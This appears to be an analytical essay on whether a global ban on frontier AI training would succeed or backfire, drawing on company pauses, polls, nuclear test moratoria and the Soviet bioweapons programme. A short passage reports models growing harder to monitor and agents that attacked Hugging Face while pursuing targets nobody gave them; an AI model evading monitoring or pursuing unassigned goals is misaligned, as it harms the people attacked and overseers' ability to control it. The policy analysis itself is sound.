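On 30 November both leading companies went further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. According to the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay would last at least six weeks and did not follow any incident. The announcement also says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

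The delay is a real setback for Anthropic, which accepted it soon after going public. But smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says this will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, because one company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone.

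An OpenAI essay proposed limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. Brockman, who had helped to fund the campaign against strict regulation, co-wrote it. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal would rely on companies agreeing with one another.

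Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants a ban. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if every country stopped together. The critic thezvi therefore asked him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

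Support for restraint has grown since 2023. Laboratories that did nothing after the first letter have now stopped some of their own training and asked for limits on it. But no company has announced a pause close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks the world could use, and no government has given up a large advantage. Concern rose in 2023, lost influence over the next two years and returned after the incidents of 2026, rather than fading steadily as the critics' premise predicts. If concern depends on incidents, a ban might be easiest to pass just after one and hardest to keep during a long quiet period.

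### What the public wants

Most Americans polled have favoured slowing AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 YouGov mentioned the pause letter to about 20,800 adults and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development; 58% said yes. The same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 people a differently worded question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its question differed from the earlier ones, so the higher figure isn't evidence that opinion had moved.

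In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. About four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people must have held both views. They might support a ban that China also obeyed but turn against it at the first report of Chinese cheating.

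None of these polls asked people what they would give up. A voter who supports a pause in a survey may feel differently when it delays a medicine or puts a relative out of work, and may care more about prices and health care when choosing a candidate.

### People who see no danger to avert

Some opponents of a ban would reject it even if everyone obeyed it. Yann LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to lead AI research at Meta, opposed the pause proposed in 2023. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying in 1925 about the safety of jet airliners, which engineers made safe gradually as they built them.

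One critic, replying in the magazine Persuasion to Miotti's call for a treaty, rejects the danger on other grounds. He or she argues that intelligence is a collection of different skills, so it makes little sense to talk of machines overtaking people. The critic sees AI that writes programs as the latest in a long line of tools that make programming easier, and expects self-improvement to level off, as most processes do. The critic also calls it preposterous that machines would form their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity, and would regulate powerful systems but fears that a ban would stop AI from helping against real threats, for example by designing a universal vaccine.

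It is reasonable to expect improvement to level off, but that could happen far above human ability. A system can also be dangerous without having a single measurable intelligence, if it is good enough at the relevant skills, such as hacking. The reply's least convincing claim is that people can now follow what AI models are doing by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing targets that nobody had given them. That attack falls far short of showing that AI could exterminate anyone, so a reader can accept these criticisms and still think the danger is small.

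This disagreement would make a ban harder to sustain even if it began with wide support. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that rules work badly when the people subject to them consider them foolish, and some of those people are distinguished scientists. Ten years under a ban without a catastrophe would probably not win them over, because both sides would have predicted that outcome. Supporters would say the ban had worked, and LeCun's allies would say there had never been anything to prevent.

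## How a ban could increase the work it forbids

A ban that loses support or misses some violators could still slow dangerous work. But critics argue that a failed ban would be worse than none, because it would speed up the forbidden work or leave it to less careful people. They describe several ways this could happen, each requiring particular conditions.

### Work that moves or speeds up elsewhere

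In the oldest version of the argument, careful developers obey the ban, and their staff and investors move to places where it does not apply. McGinnis feared that a ban would strengthen rogue nations. He also argued that a government-backed project to build harmless AI could help prevent dangers from other kinds of AI if it kept a lead in computing power. He thought the world would lose that protection because a ban would close the project too.

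Migration would make matters worse only if the researchers could go somewhere with enough chips. A small country outside the agreement might welcome them but have few machines for them to use. They are even less likely to end up working for terrorists. Goertzel and Pitt observe that much knowledge about dangerous technologies is already public, yet terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because few of their members can turn published research into working systems. They admit that nobody can measure how much protection this lack of skill provides. It provides no protection against a government with its own universities and data centres.

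Countries that stay outside a ban might also speed up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race to general AI is worth 100 to a country and that a serious attempt costs 20. A country with a 5% chance of winning would not compete, because its attempt is worth only 5 on average. If the leading countries join the ban and its chance rises to 50%, the attempt is worth 50, which is more than it costs, so the country now has a reason to enter the race.

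A ban by one country is very exposed to this problem, but a ban that includes both the United States and China is much less exposed, provided that they also restrict chip sales to everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Once a newcomer caught up, it would have nobody to copy, and its progress would probably slow.

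### A ban as a signal

To justify a ban, leaders would have to explain that superintelligence might overpower armies. Some governments that had thought of AI as a commercial matter might then decide they needed it. Katzke and Futerman's argument allows for this, since they assume that a state has no motive to race unless it knows what superintelligence could do for it.

A ban on publishing AI research would leave a gap in the journals, and that gap could itself be a signal. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had already reported the British project.

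The reply is that governments have already heard that general AI would bring power, so a ban would tell them little new. In 2024, as Katzke and Futerman report, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. A ban would also carry a warning that the builder might lose control, which makes the technology less attractive. The worst case is a government that believes the claim about power but dismisses the warning, perhaps as a trick by the leading countries to keep others from catching up.

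### Rushing before a ban and after it

Governments need months or years to negotiate a treaty, and developers who expect one have a reason to finish their largest projects first. The incentive is stronger if existing models stay legal, as they would under the MIRI draft. Barnett warns that states could also stockpile chips before a ban to keep some unmonitored computing power.

Something like this happened with nuclear tests, where a moratorium seems to have moved American tests to other years more than it prevented them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to suspend testing from the end of October 1958. By the usual count, the United States carried out 32 tests in 1957 and 77 in 1958, many of them in the last weeks before the deadline. It carried out none in the next two years. The Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, and within two months it had exploded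 the largest bomb ever made. The United States followed with 10 tests that year and 96 in 1962. It averaged about 37 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, slightly more than in 1957.

The comparison isn't exact. A crisis over Berlin had raised tensions by 1961, and in 1962 both sides had reason to hurry because they were discussing a more lasting agreement. But the episode is a reason to take seriously the fear of a rush just before a moratorium starts or just after it ends.

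Developers rushing to train models before a ban takes effect can use only the chips they have. By the earlier estimate, a frontier-sized training run would take almost five months even on 100,000 chips. Governments could reduce the rush by limiting training first and counting the chips later, or by applying the limit to any model whose training finishes after the announcement.

The rush after a ban could be larger because chips and ideas would pile up during it. Suppose the largest training run would grow fourfold each year without a pause, and chip stocks keep growing at that rate during a two-year pause. The first run after the pause could then be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Nora Belrose, who also warned that a long ban could lead to tyranny, made a version of this argument in 2023.

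People sometimes overstate this effect. Developers would have reached the 16-fold run on the same date without the moratorium, so the pause has not made the dangerous system arrive sooner. They have lost the chance to study a model of intermediate size and learn from its failures, but researchers have had two years to study the models that already existed. The stock of chips would probably also grow more slowly, since companies would have less reason to buy machines they could not use for training.

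Regulators could remove most of the jump by raising the limit in steps and waiting after each one. This works only if the moratorium ends in an orderly way. If it collapses because one side cheats, everybody will start the largest training run they can.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Countries that join a ban might also break it out of fear. A government that suspects others of cheating may keep a secret programme as insurance, and rivals that learn of it may start their own. Critics can point to the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty against biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

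The programme began in 1928, long before the treaty, and by the late 1960s it was making little progress. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, suggests two reasons. Senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made the programme unnecessary, and Soviet biology had not recovered from the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had forced on the country's scientists. According to one scientist who later worked in the programme, the military command had considered closing it.

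In November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its own biological weapons programme, and it later destroyed its stocks. Britain had already proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two governments removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

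At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Its scientists were to use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs deadlier, hardier and resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, although its stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Tucker and Vogel estimate that the chemical and biological programmes together employed tens of thousands of people.

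Secrecy on this scale depended on a cover story. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines but answered to a directorate of the armed forces. The Soviet Union's large civilian biotechnology industry made the story believable. Officials classified the programme more strictly than nuclear weapons, and very few people knew about it, even on the General Staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to send inspectors.

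The full extent of the Soviet bioweapons programme became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Exposure did not stop the programme at once. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the weapons and repeatedly denied that they existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and promised to close it, but he left the officers who had run it in their posts. That September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, then stalled the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote.

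The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* places the treaty and the expansion at the same time, but that does not show that the treaty caused the expansion. A treaty can make cheating more valuable, because an enemy that trusts it is less likely to prepare. Zilinskas thinks that the Soviet General Staff wanted weapons that its enemies did not know about and so could not defend themselves against.

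But Soviet leaders made their decision before they signed the treaty, and the treaty is not among the six causes Zilinskas lists. Those include the existing programme, fear of the United States and China, the army's habit of copying Western technology, and the ambition of Soviet biologists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted his country to catch up in genetics and presented it as a source of weapons. He is supposed to have said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine.

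The last cause he lists is the programme's good chance of staying secret. Inspections might have reduced that chance, so the treaty's weakness probably mattered more than its existence. The history fits the view that the convention failed to stop the expansion much better than the view that it caused it. The convention may still have affected how the Soviet Union kept its weapons, since a country that has signed such a treaty can no longer openly use them as a deterrent.

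The scientists, at least, really did fear that the Americans were cheating. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that his visit had been superficial. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged the suspicion. They had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on claims that the American programme continued in secret. Officials learned of this early in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of the year.

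Historians are unsure how much the deception mattered. A long history of the programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that the false stories may have led to the massive expansion of work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and with senior scientists from the programme that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee documents that researchers have obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Both claims could be true if the stories influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union wanted but not whether it would cheat.

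The most worrying part of this history for an AI ban is that the United States kept its promise and many people in the Soviet Union did not believe it had. Inspections would have to catch cheats and also convince suspicious governments that honest ones were complying. Unlike the convention, the MIRI draft restricts research and includes inspections, but either leading power could still block inspectors from a suspected site. If one did, a false rumour about the site might be enough to make the other start a secret project.

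The chain reaction that critics fear did not happen here, because the United States never restarted its weapons programme. Sources also disagree about whether the secret work eventually helped others. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* that its knowledge spread to rogue regimes and terrorists. Leitenberg found almost no sign of this, and he says Western funding to convert the laboratories made it clear that many had moved to civilian work.

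### Methods that need fewer chips

A legal limit on computing power gives researchers more reason to look for ways to manage with less, so the limit could become ineffective sooner.

The closest test so far is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips and of the machines that make them. Koonin lists "indigenous development" among the ways countries have got round export controls, and critics say China is now doing the same.

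China had already decided to build up its chip industry before the US imposed export controls. It created a state investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority in its 2015 industrial plan. But the controls gave Chinese technology companies, which had preferred to buy from Nvidia, a reason to buy from Huawei, and this gave domestic chipmakers the customers they needed to improve. In 2023 Huawei surprised many Americans by releasing a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The next year Beijing set up a third investment fund of about 344 billion yuan, roughly as much as the first two combined.

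The controls also made the chips harder to produce, because Chinese factories could not buy the best machines. In 2025 the American official in charge of export controls estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. He had an interest in showing that the policy worked, but few people doubt that the gap was large. The controls therefore seem to have made China more determined to make chips but less able to do so.

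The evidence on efficient models centres on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. DeepSeek's engineers described in detail how they had reduced the time that chips spent waiting for data from one another, which they would have had less reason to do with better chips. But the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained earlier that year that its main problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money. Amodei, who supports the controls, argued in January 2025 that the model's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend in efficiency.

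This evidence suggests that scarcity changed what some good engineers worked on. The evidence that scarcity made Chinese AI more advanced than it would otherwise have been is much weaker. It cannot settle the question, because nobody can compare the real China with one that had free access to Nvidia's best chips. American companies, which don't face these controls, look for the same savings because cheaper training lets them build larger models.

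A ban on research as well as on large training runs could reduce work on efficiency. Suppose that researchers now spend 40% of their effort on saving computing power. A cap that left research legal might double that share to 80%, and work on efficiency would double with it. If research became illegal too and total effort fell to a tenth of today's level, the top of Scher's speculative range, the same 80% share would equal 8% of today's total effort, so work on efficiency would fall by four-fifths. The danger of driving researchers towards methods that need less computing power is therefore mainly an argument against a compute cap on its own. The remaining researchers would be working in secret, though, and outsiders might not learn of a breakthrough in time to lower the cap.

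### An inspectorate that could build the system

To enforce a ban effectively, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, who can do the research and which methods are too dangerous to permit. That is much of what someone would need to build a superintelligence. A violator could learn which ideas experts considered promising just from the list of forbidden research.

Goertzel and Pitt write that a small group entrusted with dangerous AI could fail if outsiders took over its leadership or used force, or if a member joined a rival for money or power. They were writing about closed AI projects, but an inspectorate would have the same weaknesses. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Scher and colleagues accept that checking compliance with their own agreement could leak sensitive information.

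This danger is greatest if one organisation controls the machines, the experts and the secrets. The MIRI draft partly separates them. The chips would stay with their owners on national territory, and American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other as well as the developers. The inspectors would learn even less if the monitoring software reported only violations. A leading AI company already has chips, experts and secret methods in one place and is openly trying to build more capable systems, so an inspectorate would hardly pose a new kind of risk.

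Gathering chips in monitored buildings would help inspectors find violations, but it could also help a country that left the agreement to start forbidden work quickly, because its once-scattered chips would already be collected, catalogued and in working order. Keeping the connections between groups of chips slow, as the draft allows, would give other countries some extra time, since engineers would have to rewire the data centre before they could train a large model efficiently.

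### A leaky ban compared with open competition

None of these effects shows by itself that a ban would be worse than no ban. A ban that some evade should be compared with having no ban, rather than with perfect compliance. Without a ban, companies and states would continue to compete, with the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, but they believe racing is more dangerous.

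In a simple model, 20 projects are trying to build dangerous AI, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A ban that is only partly enforced closes some of the projects but makes the rest more dangerous, because they work in secret and cannot ask outsiders for help. The table shows how high each remaining project's chance of causing a catastrophe can rise before the total risk is as high as it was without the ban.

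| Projects left under the ban | Break-even risk for each | Compared with 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 2 times |
| 4 | 9.6% | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 18% | 9 times |
| 1 | 33% | 17 times |

If all projects are equally dangerous and a ban closes four-fifths of them, the rest have to become almost five times as dangerous before the ban increases the total risk. However, closing weak projects reduces the risk very little. If nearly all the danger comes from five leading developers with a 5% risk each, and a ban stops three of them, the total risk rises once the other two become more than about 2.4 times as dangerous.

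The model leaves out time, and it assumes that every project matters separately. Perhaps whoever builds superintelligence first will decide the outcome for everyone, as McGinnis's hope for a protective AI suggests. Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe from the winner of an open race. Under a ban, let *c* be the chance that a covert project succeeds before the ban ends, and *x* the risk if it does. If no covert project succeeds, developers build the system legally after the ban, with risk *a*. The ban reduces the total risk when

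*c* × *x* + (1 − *c*) × *a* < *d*.

Suppose that open competition carries a 10% risk and that a covert project has a one-in-four chance of success.

| Risk when developers finally build it legally | Break-even risk from a covert project |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 8% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% |

If researchers use the delay to halve the risk of building superintelligence, a ban makes matters worse only if a covert project is more than two and a half times as dangerous as an open one. If they learn nothing, a ban makes matters worse even if the covert project is only slightly more dangerous. The critics' premise therefore depends as much on what safety researchers do during a ban as on what violators do.

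The ways a ban could backfire affect different parts of the formula. Migration, faster work by outsiders and cheaper methods all raise *c*. Secrecy and the arrival of less careful developers both raise *x*. A sudden collapse followed by a rush raises *a*. A rush before the ban adds a risk that the formula leaves out, because the rush happens before the ban has prevented anything.

A ban by the United States alone would do badly on this test. If a Chinese company caught up within six months and carried on, *c* would be close to 1, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether that company was more careful than the American ones. A ban that both countries enforced, at home and on their chip exports, might keep *c* low for several years. During that time, the world would be safer even if a covert project were considerably more dangerous than an open one, as long as researchers were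 making progress on control.
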